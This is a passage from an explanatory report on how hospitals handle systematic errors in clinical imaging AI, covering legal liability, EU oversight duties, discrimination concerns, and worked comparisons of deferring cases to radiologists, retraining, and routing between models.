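| The hospital deferred the film and the radiologist missed the fluid | The radiologist for the reading, the hospital for staffing and display | The radiologist and the employer, if the reading was negligent | The radiologist or hospital, if at fault under national law |
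| The film should have gone to a radiologist and did not | Whoever designed and checked the routing rule | The hospital or developer; also the radiologist, if one accepted the AI's answer | The developer for a defective built-in rule, the hospital for its own |

**The developer knew and did not retrain.** Hospitals usually can't retrain a closed product, so the developer controls the permanent fix. Retraining may take a year, but a warning takes days and lets hospitals send the affected films to clinicians in the meantime. A hospital that receives the warning and does nothing takes on much of the blame. In the EU, the warning may not protect the developer because, according to the new directive's preamble, information supplied with a product can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

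Developers have little legal reason to fear that retraining a model will look like an admission. US federal courts don't accept a later fix as proof of negligence or of a defect, and most states have a similar rule. Under the EU directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. An audit is a bigger legal risk, since it can show that the company knew about the problem. But a company that never checks for subgroups on which its model performs poorly may be negligent, and under the EU directive its ignorance is usually no defence.

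**The retrained model made a new error.** In the earlier comparison of the two chest-tube models, retraining corrected 17 untreated effusions and introduced one new miss. If that miss was the woman's film, her lawyer will point out that the old version would have caught it. One new miss doesn't prove carelessness when the update prevented many more. The developer's position is much weaker if it tested only overall accuracy, or released a version that fell outside its own limits.

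A hospital that retrains a model takes on some of the developer's risk. If it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, the EU directive treats the hospital as the manufacturer. Substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new rules, because the modified version counts as newly placed on the market. Adjusting a threshold within the range that the vendor's instructions allow is unlikely to count as substantial modification.

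**The hospital deferred the film and the radiologist erred.** Whether a missed diagnosis is malpractice depends on what a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen on the film and done about it. If most would have missed the fluid, the radiologist may not be at fault, but the hospital may be if it knew that such patients needed an ultrasound and didn't provide one. The hospital is also responsible if its queue was so long that the film was read too late. The vendor could share the blame if its display made a withheld answer look like a negative one. That misreading may explain some of the missed treatments in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

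**The film should have gone to a radiologist.** If the AI closed the case alone, no clinician saw the film, so a claim against an individual doctor would be hard to make. With a fixed exclusion, the failure is easy to prove because every film without a tube was supposed to go to a radiologist and this one didn't. A confidence threshold, however, may have worked as designed. The dispute is then over whether it was reasonable to rely on the model's confidence to catch an error it makes with high confidence.

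The company behind IDx-DR, the autonomous software for diabetic eye disease, has said it accepts liability for the software's errors and carries malpractice insurance. A hospital buying other autonomous software could ask for the same in the contract. But when the AI only advises, a radiologist who accepted "no effusion" and signed the report looks much like any other radiologist who missed the fluid. The hospital would still have to explain why it showed the radiologist advice it knew to be unreliable.

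### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

On 23 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case (Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The main evidence comes from Bernstein, Baird and colleagues' *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which the journal *NEJM AI* published on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

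The participants were 1,334 US adults, according to a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan, and decided whether to side with the patient or the radiologist. In some versions an AI had also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI had flagged it.

| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
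|---|---|---|
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Fewer participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case where the AI had raised an alarm, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the case where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from a half to a third when participants learned the false omission rate, which is the percentage of the AI's negative results that are wrong.

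The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the study can't show how often overruling an AI leads to a lawsuit. Participants also judged a short written case without deliberating as a jury would. For a systematic error such as the missed effusions, the comparison with an AI that also missed the abnormality is more worrying, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong "no effusion" may be safer in court than one who misses the same fluid after the AI has flagged it. That gives doctors a legal reason to follow the AI even where it performs poorly.

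Error rates can also mislead a jury. The chest-tube model misses 70% of untreated effusions, yet on films without a tube only 28 of its 780 negative answers are wrong, a false omission rate of 3.6%. The rate is low only because most of these patients have no effusion. A lawyer or expert who explains the model's record to a jury should therefore also give its sensitivity in the patient's subgroup.

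The same research team later tested whether the order of reading matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed under one of two workflows. In one, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist also read it before seeing the AI's result. Bettelheim reports that reading the scan twice could reduce the doctor's malpractice risk. It takes more time, but it fits the earlier advice to have clinicians record their own decision first.

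Evidence on treatment advice is similar. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision, made with advice from an AI, had harmed a patient. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US adults rated accepting the advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians, whose views resemble those of court-appointed experts, rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly.

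These differences are less than one point on the scale, and the study measured opinions about a written case, not verdicts. But the differences are evidence against the common worry that malpractice law will stop doctors from following AI.

Jurors seem to punish radiologists for disagreeing with the AI, and deferral avoids that conflict by giving the radiologist no AI answer to reject. The protection is complete only if the hospital can prove what the radiologist saw, because the software may have stored an answer for monitoring. A patient's lawyer who obtains that answer could present it as a warning that the radiologist ignored.

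### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the manufacturer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider's instructions must describe known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of patients.

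A hospital that uses such a system has duties as well. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and suspend use. A hospital that discovers a serious systematic error must therefore act before the next version arrives.

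These duties will apply to medical devices only from August 2027, or later if the proposed postponement goes through, so the Product Liability Directive takes effect first. The AI Act does not itself entitle patients to compensation, but once its duties apply, a breach could support a claim under the directive. A court can presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

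The Act doesn't require a clinician to look at every case. Software that reports normal films without a clinician can comply if people supervise it adequately, for instance by reading a random sample and stopping the system when errors rise. Data-protection law separately restricts significant decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives the person a right to human intervention.

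### Responsibility with or without control

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. In guidance from April 2024, it said that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. It expects them to be able to justify following or rejecting an AI's recommendation. The guidance isn't law and doesn't decide who pays compensation, but it could influence how boards treat complaints.

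The American Medical Association (AMA) wants responsibility spread more widely, and its October 2026 framework divides it among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a buyer cover the vendor's legal costs and damages. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA reasons that doctors shouldn't be the last safeguard for patients when other people control much of how the technology is built and used.

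In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes extra monitoring duties that don't account for a product's actual risk.

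Doctors are divided over who should be legally responsible for harm from AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Deferral can be a good way to keep responsibility with clinicians. On a deferred film, the radiologist makes the decision, can ask for another test, and doesn't have to contest a machine's answer. The patient has a named professional who can explain the decision, and who has training, a licence and insurance. None of this applies when the AI clears a film by itself.

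The objection is that clinicians get the blame without controlling the conditions they work under. They usually don't choose the routing rule, the number of films or the time available for each. They may also look worse as the system gets safer. Without deferral, the chest-tube model misses 28 untreated effusions in 1,000 films. If it defers all films without a tube and radiologists miss 10% of the effusions, four misses remain, but all four are attributed to radiologists. A hospital that compares its radiologists' miss rates before and after deferral could conclude that they had become careless.

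Public opinion may reinforce this. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-jury research, told AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to be better able to protect themselves from liability.

Each argument is right about a different decision. A radiologist can fairly be held accountable for their reading of a deferred film if they had enough time, the relevant history and the power to order another test, but not for a film that never reached them or a rule that sent them more films than anyone could read carefully. The hospital should therefore name one person responsible for the routing rule and give the clinicians who receive the routed cases a way to have the rule changed or suspended.

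### Unequal treatment of patients

Deferral also means treating patients differently. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, object that withholding uncertain predictions creates two tracks, one with AI and one without. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups that are rare in the training data, so members of these groups more often end up on the track without AI, with longer waits and less consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues analyse this under UK law, using loans and the risk of reoffending as examples.

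Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Applied to a hospital, the test has three steps:

1. The patient identifies the rule, such as a confidence threshold that applies to everyone.
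2. The patient shows that it puts their group at a disadvantage, for example because the group waits longer for a result.
3. The hospital shows that the rule reduces errors and that no less discriminatory alternative would do.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, because this puts everyone through the same process and doesn't discard information. They accept that this approach may not improve decisions, and that biased overrides could make them worse.

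But patients may be better off on the unaided track. Sargeant and colleagues themselves consider withholding the AI's answer justified only if clinicians make fewer errors without it, and a hospital can often show this for a known systematic error. In the chest-tube example, radiologists detect 90% of untreated effusions and the AI detects 30%. Showing clinicians the AI's answer for the sake of equal treatment would leave more of these patients undiagnosed, and a warning beside the answer might not prevent that, because clinicians often follow wrong advice.

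Medicine also differs from the two examples in the paper. A loan officer can't tell any better than the model whether an applicant will repay, because it hasn't happened yet, whereas a radiologist can look for fluid that is already there and order an ultrasound to confirm it.

This reply depends on evidence about the group concerned. A confidence threshold can defer a group's cases even if clinicians do no better on them, so the patients wait longer without benefit. It can also be unfair in the opposite way, by leaving a group with an AI that performs badly for it. The hospital should compare errors and waiting times on both tracks by age, sex and race, and look at patients' outcomes, not just at who received AI.

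A routing rule also carries more legal risk if it names a group, which a fixed exclusion might do but a confidence threshold doesn't. In UK law, treating someone less favourably because of their sex or race is direct discrimination, which has almost no defence. A hospital that excluded women from an AI service would have to argue that care without AI is no less favourable to them. Excluding cases by the actual cause of the error, such as dense breast tissue or an unfamiliar scanner, is legally safer and usually more accurate.

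The argument also affects how long deferral should last. Sargeant and colleagues consider a discrimination claim stronger if the disparity comes from a correctable fault in the model, and they list recalibration among the less discriminatory alternatives. A hospital can reasonably defer a group's cases to clinicians while the developer prepares a correction, but doing so for years would be harder to defend if a tested correction was available.

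A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services made health-care providers responsible for trying to prevent discrimination caused by the algorithms they use in patient care. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objected that the rule creates new liability for physicians who rely on such tools. A US hospital should check which of these duties currently apply.

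### Records to keep

In each of the four situations, the outcome turns on who knew what and when. For every case, the hospital should be able to retrieve:

- the versions of the model and routing rule, and the threshold in force at the time
- the AI's answer and score, including any answer that the software withheld
- whether the rule deferred the case, and why
- what the clinician saw, and whether they saw it before or after making a first decision
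- the clinician's first and final decisions, with a short reason for overruling the AI
- the times at which the case entered the queue and a clinician opened it
- the confirmed diagnosis, once available.

The hospital also needs a file on each systematic error. It should contain the audit that revealed the error, the date the hospital told the developer, the developer's reply, and the decision to retrain the model, defer cases to clinicians or carry on, with the name of the person who made it. The file should also include the test results for each subgroup and the estimates behind the routing rule, such as how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the hospital decided to accept some errors because it lacked staff, it should record that decision and the reason, since this is easier to defend than an apparent oversight.

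Some of the evidence about who is accountable is easy to collect. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep the AI's findings permanently on their archived images. The finding alone doesn't show whether the radiologist saw it before signing the report, so the software has to record that separately.

The AI Act requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short to cover later liability claims. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims can arise up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The hospital should therefore keep the case records at least as long as the patient's medical record, in a form it can still read after replacing the software.

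## Deciding between retraining, routing and both

A hospital usually has to respond to a systematic error before it has all the facts. The cause may still be uncertain, the developer may not have promised a date for a correction, and new patients arrive every day. Six questions lead to a decision:

1. Is the harm serious enough to stop now? If the errors could kill or permanently injure patients and staff can't tell which cases the error affects, the hospital should suspend the AI and return every case to clinicians.
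2. Can staff or software recognise the affected cases in advance? If so, the hospital can keep those cases from the AI and go on using it for the rest.
3. Do clinicians do better on these cases? If not, deferral only adds work, and the patients need a different test.
4. Is the cause one that training can correct? More training helps with a shortcut or a lack of examples, but not with information that the input lacks.
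5. Are there enough good labels, both to train a new model and to test it?
6. Who may change the model, and how soon? With a closed product, this is usually the vendor, which may also need a regulator's approval.

A hospital can often answer questions 1 to 3 within days, and the answers determine how it handles its next patients. Questions 4 to 6 take longer to answer, and they determine whether deferral is temporary or long-term.

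Suspension is the most drastic response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, reserves it for cases where it is necessary and lists retraining, recalibration, redesigned alerts and narrower conditions of use as alternatives. Suspension can harm patients by delaying their results. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. Yousef and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for a warning and a stop in advance, so that nobody has to invent them during an incident.

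They also treat retraining as an option to consider after an investigation, not as an automatic response to every change. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, likewise recommends that developers find the cause first and repeat all the original tests after changing a model.

The answer to question 5 depends partly on how quickly outcomes arrive. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after release, reports that outcomes typically take one to three days to arrive for a model that predicts transfer to intensive care, and three to 14 days for one that predicts sepsis.

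### When a clinician's opinion changes the decision

A clinician can know something that the AI doesn't and still not improve the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of asking a clinician equals the average, over the opinions the clinician might give, of

(loss if the hospital keeps the AI's decision) − (loss of the best decision given the clinician's opinion).

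Suppose the AI gives a film a 5% probability of disease. The clinician suspects disease on one such film in ten, which raises the probability to 30%. On the others, it falls to about 2%. If a miss does 5 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the hospital should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/6. At 30%, the expected harm is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 units if the hospital does nothing and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 if it acts. Asking the clinician therefore reduces expected harm by 0.8 units on one film in ten, or an average of 0.08 per film. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, the hospital would act only above 50%, so asking the clinician would not change its decision or reduce expected harm.

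Shah and colleagues tested this with an X-ray classifier and five radiologists who had each read 500 films for five findings. For each combination of radiologist and finding, they checked whether the films on which the radiologist's opinion added the most information were also those on which it improved the decision the most. When all errors counted equally, this was usually so, with an average correlation of 0.48. When misses counted five times as much as false alarms, the correlation was about zero. When false alarms counted five times as much as misses, the radiologist's opinion changed any decision in only seven of the 25 combinations.

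A hospital that chooses cases for review because the clinician and the AI disagree could therefore waste much of the clinicians' time. But the study combined the two opinions with a statistical model, whereas a clinician who takes over a deferred case decides it and can order more tests. The method also needs accurate probabilities. The AI doesn't provide these where it makes confident systematic errors, so the hospital has to estimate them from confirmed cases in the subgroup.

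### A worked comparison

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 films a month by itself, and 800 of them belong to a subgroup on which it does badly. Disease is present in 10% of films, both in the subgroup and outside it. The AI misses 40 of the 80 diseased films in the subgroup, and clinicians would miss 20. A retrained model would miss 16, but its sensitivity on other films would be one percentage point lower, which means about nine more misses a month among the 920 diseased films outside the subgroup.

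| Response | Misses in the subgroup | Extra misses elsewhere | Misses avoided per month | Clinicians' reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Defer the subgroup | 20 | 0 | 20 | 53 hours |
| New model for all films | 16 | 9 | 15 | None |
| New model for the subgroup, old model for the rest | 16 | 0 | 24 | None |

The reading time assumes four minutes for each of the 800 films. The new model is better than the clinicians in the subgroup, but using it for every film avoids fewer misses than deferral, because the subgroup is small and the slight loss of accuracy elsewhere affects many more patients.

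The figure for deferral is the easiest to get wrong. If the hospital estimated the clinicians' 20 misses from ordinary reading, they could miss more under deferral. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed about a third more needed treatments when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. A similar rise here would mean 27 misses, and deferral would avoid only 13. The hospital should measure clinicians' performance on films it has deferred.

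### Six months' delay and more false alarms

The new model may take six months to arrive, while deferral can start at once. The table shows the total misses avoided from the day the hospital finds the error.

| Response | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer permanently | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Wait, then use the new model for all films | 0 | 89 | 266 |
| Wait, then use the new model for the subgroup only | 0 | 144 | 432 |
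| Defer for six months, then use the new model for the subgroup only | 120 | 264 | 552 |

A hospital that only waits for the better model takes three years to match the total misses avoided by one that defers cases to clinicians from the start, because the new model avoids only four more misses a month than clinicians do. Deferring cases during the wait avoids 120 more misses than waiting alone and takes 320 hours of reading. Permanent deferral would take 640 hours every year.

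False alarms can change the order. Suppose the old model and the clinicians each wrongly flag 5% of the 720 healthy films in the subgroup, and the new model flags 10%, which is 36 more false alarms a month. Suppose the new model also wrongly flags one percentage point more of the 8,280 healthy films elsewhere, another 83. If a miss is as harmful as ten false alarms, the monthly benefit, counted in false alarms, is:

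- 200 for deferral
- 204 for using the new model in the subgroup only (240 − 36)
- 29 for using it for all films (148 − 36 − 83).

If a miss is only as harmful as five false alarms, deferral has the largest benefit, equal to 100 fewer false alarms, compared with 84 for using the new model in the subgroup only. Using the new model for all films would then do more harm than good. But 53 hours of clinicians' time is a lot for an added benefit equal to 16 fewer false alarms, so many hospitals would still choose the new model for the subgroup.

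### Routing between two models

In the example, it is best to use the new model only for the films on which it is better. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, developed this idea for competitions in which outsiders look for a model's weak spots. Participants must submit a rule that identifies a group and a model that does better on that group than the old one. This requirement excludes groups that are hard for every model. If the organisers confirm the improvement on data the participant hasn't seen, the updated system uses the new model for cases in the group and the old model for all others.

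The total error rate then falls by the subgroup's share of cases multiplied by the improvement within it. In the example, the subgroup makes up 8% of films and its error rate falls by 3 percentage points (24/800), so the overall rate falls by 0.24 points, or 24 fewer errors per 10,000 films. Nobody outside the subgroup is worse off, because their films still go to the old model.

Groups can overlap, so a later correction for elderly patients might undo an earlier one for patients without a chest tube. The algorithm prevents nearly all such reversals by returning a group to an earlier version of the model when that version worked better for it. But Globus-Harris and colleagues stress that routing between models cannot make up for patients or measurements missing from the data. If a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the hospital probably needs to collect new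 data.

Training a model for a small group is also difficult. In the student competition that *Diversified Ensembling* (2024) describes, only 11 of 45 teams had an update accepted in a month. One difficulty was that a model trained only on a small group tends to learn the peculiarities of those few cases. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes training the group's model on everyone, weighting each patient by an estimate of how likely they are to belong to the group, given their other characteristics. The model can then learn from similar patients outside the group.

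Mistakes in recognising the subgroup matter less with two models than with deferral. Suppose the software wrongly places 5% of the other 9,200 films in the subgroup. Under deferral, clinicians read 460 more films, which takes 31 hours. With two models, those films go to a model that is one percentage point less sensitive, which should add about one miss every two months.

Running two models means monitoring, updating and securing both. A hospital using a closed product usually can't add a second model itself, and a vendor that adds one has to treat it as a change to the device.

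### Deferring first and narrowing later

If training can correct the cause, the best course is usually to combine the two responses:

1. The hospital defers the whole subgroup at once, by a feature that staff can check. The AI goes on reading these films in the background, so that the hospital has its answers for comparison.
2. The developer finds the cause and retrains the model.
3. The hospital or developer tests the new model on fresh cases from the subgroup, against both the old model and the clinicians.
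4. If it passes, the hospital gives the new model part of the subgroup and reduces deferral in steps.

Deferral without retraining can leave clinicians with most of the cases when images are unfamiliar to the AI. In Zhan's glaucoma study, the routing system deferred about a quarter of the photographs from the collection the AI was trained on, but four-fifths of those from the least familiar collection, where the AI was right only half the time.

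Retraining can also make it safe to defer only the cases on which the model is unsure, which sends fewer cases to clinicians. Such a confidence threshold often fails to defer the model's errors in the worst-performing group, but Jones and colleagues found that thresholds helped every group after training that concentrated on the worst one. A hospital could therefore defer all 800 films at first and, once the new model has passed its tests, defer only the films in the subgroup that the model is unsure about.

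The test in step 3 has to show that the new model is good enough, because a worse model can easily pass a test that only checks for proof of harm, especially with few cases. In an example from *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026), an update lowers a subgroup's score by 20 points, the hospital would tolerate a loss of 5, and the measurement has a standard error of 10. A rule that releases the update unless the data prove harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires the data to rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

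The weaker rule performs worse when there are many subgroups. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 subgroups, one of which lost slightly more than the limit allowed. The update passed in 99.7% of trials under the weaker rule, which looked for harm and was corrected for the number of comparisons, and in 2.6% under the strict rule. The strict rule needs no such correction because every subgroup must pass, but it often rejects good updates. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent subgroups, it passes in all ten only 35% of the time. In the team's experiments on images of handwritten digits, the strict rule kept the old model every time because there was too little data. Such a failure is tolerable if the hospital still sends the subgroup's cases to clinicians, because patients don't have to go back to the faulty model while the hospital collects more cases.

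Small overall gains deserve particular suspicion. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked updates that had looked better on the data used to choose them. Among updates with a gain of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% did not improve performance on new data, depending on the collection of datasets. Among those with a gain above two points, at most 4% failed to improve it. In the worked example, using the new model for all films avoids 15 misses in 10,000 films, which raises overall accuracy by only 0.15 points but accuracy in the subgroup by 3 points. Sunaryono mostly tested simpler models than image classifiers, so the percentages may not apply here, but judging a correction by its effect on the subgroup is safer.

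### Cases that never get a label

A clinician reads every deferred film, so deferral also produces labels. These labels cover only the cases that the routing rule deferred, which limits their use for retraining and monitoring. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of either the humans or the machine on the remaining cases.

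A routing rule that learns from these labels can make its own mistakes permanent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* demonstrates this with a rule that estimates a language model's accuracy at each confidence level from expert-reviewed answers. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviewed answers at some level, the rule stops deferring there and receives no more labels, so an estimate that was too high is never corrected. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics questions, this rule deferred between 15% and 31% of questions. Its cost exceeded that of the best possible rule by between 11 and 10,658, and the runs that deferred least tended to have the highest costs.

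The low starting estimate in the paper's rule prevented this failure in its tests, but it wouldn't reveal a low-accuracy subgroup within a confidence level. Suppose a model gives 1,000 highly confident answers and is right on 95% of 920 of them, but on only half of the other 80, which form the subgroup. Its average accuracy is 91.4%, so a rule that requires 90% would accept all 1,000 answers, including the subgroup's 40 errors. High confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions in the same study. When all 20 of a model's attempts gave the same answer, one model was right 79% of the time and another 68%.

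The solution is to have clinicians check a random sample of the cases the AI decides. Many hospitals would have to set this up from scratch. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that a common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports afterwards. Nash and colleagues point out that such comparisons are impossible once the AI reports films without a radiologist, and suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films it classifies as normal.

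The size of the sample determines what the hospital can conclude. If clinicians check *n* random cases and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. In the worked example, checking 200 of the 9,200 films outside the subgroup takes 13 hours a month. If clinicians find no errors in a month, the limit is 1.5%, or up to 138 errors among those films. After six months without errors, the limit falls to 0.25%, or 23 errors a month.

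The hospital can also sample suspicious cases more heavily if it weights the results. Suppose clinicians check 20% of films from a new scanner and 2% of the others. Each error they find on the new scanner represents five errors, and each one they find elsewhere represents 50. If they find six errors on the new scanner and two elsewhere, the estimated total is 6 × 5 + 2 × 50 = 130 errors.

The software should pick the random sample without regard to the AI's confidence, and clinicians should read it without seeing the AI's answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar safeguards for AI systems that grade clinical text. It allows clinicians to label the difficult cases and an AI to label the rest, but only if random audits include the AI's labels and the developer records where each label came from.

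Clinicians' labels contain errors too. In the example, clinicians miss 20 of the 80 diseased films each month, so a quarter of the diseased films would be labelled healthy in the training set. A new model trained on these labels could learn to miss the same cases. Tests against the labels would also understate a good model's performance. The new model detects 64 diseased films a month and the clinicians 60, so at least four of its correct detections would count as false alarms. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) warns that when a system trains itself on biased expert labels, the bias can spread to both the classifier and the routing rule. The hospital therefore needs a better reference for at least the test cases, such as a CT scan or the patient's later diagnosis.

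Treatment can also distort the labels. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that repeatedly refitting a risk score on outcomes that the previous score influenced can make the same patient's prediction swing widely between successive versions.

### When to end deferral

The hospital can end deferral when the new model does at least as well as clinicians on deferred cases, or falls short by so little that the clinicians' time would prevent more harm elsewhere. In the example, six months of deferral yields about 480 diseased films. If the developer trains on half of them, 240 remain for testing. Suppose the clinicians and the new model miss the same 30 films, the clinicians miss another 30 that the model catches, and the model misses another 18 that the clinicians catch. The model's sensitivity is then 5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error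 of 5.6. The model could still be slightly worse than the clinicians, but a loss of 1 point or more falls outside the margin of error. Testing on one month's films would have given a margin of nearly 10 points.

The amount of evidence needed for a change should also depend on the stakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that a blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored release, may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. A broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse needs a prospective study in the clinic.

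The hospital might first let the new model decide a random half of the subgroup while clinicians read the other half, then extend it to the rest and keep a random 10% for clinicians to check. Checking these 80 films a month would take about five hours, compared with 53 for reading the whole subgroup. The sample would contain only about eight diseased films a month, so the hospital would take time to notice a relapse. If it restored full deferral after nine or more misses among the 24 diseased films in a quarter, it would catch a return to the old miss rate of 50% about nine times in ten. If the model kept its expected miss rate of 20%, the hospital would restore deferral unnecessarily in about 4% of quarters.

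### Permanent deferral

Some cases should stay with clinicians indefinitely. If the film doesn't contain the necessary information but a clinician can examine the patient or order an ultrasound, retraining will not remove the clinician's advantage. A subgroup can also be too rare to test. If it produces ten diseased cases a year, collecting 50 takes five years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. Permanently deferring such a small group to clinicians adds little to their work.

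Law and public opinion can also require a human reader. Nash and colleagues explain that UK radiation rules currently require a human to sign every imaging report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. These are reasons to involve a clinician in every case, but they don't justify withholding the AI's help from one subgroup.

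The main argument against permanent deferral is that the comparison between the AI and clinicians behind it goes out of date. Suppose the developer doesn't correct the subgroup specifically, but each yearly version misses 15% fewer of its diseased films. The AI's 40 misses a month would fall below the clinicians' 20 with the fifth new version. A hospital that had compared the two only once would then be spending 640 hours a year for worse results. Epic's second sepsis model and the later Munich pneumothorax detector showed improvements of this size, but new versions don't always improve on the cases where improvement is needed. A newer version of one mammography product was better on cancers found at screening but no better on those that appeared between screenings, so the hospital has to test each version on the deferred subgroup.

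Clinicians' performance can also change, so hospitals should review a permanent deferral rule, perhaps once a year and whenever a new version of the model arrives. The review is fairly inexpensive because clinicians have already read the deferred films and the new version can run on them in the background. The main extra expense is confirming the diagnoses. If several versions in a row fail because information is missing, the hospital should ask the vendor to exclude the subgroup from the product's stated use, so that other hospitals don't have to discover the same error themselves.
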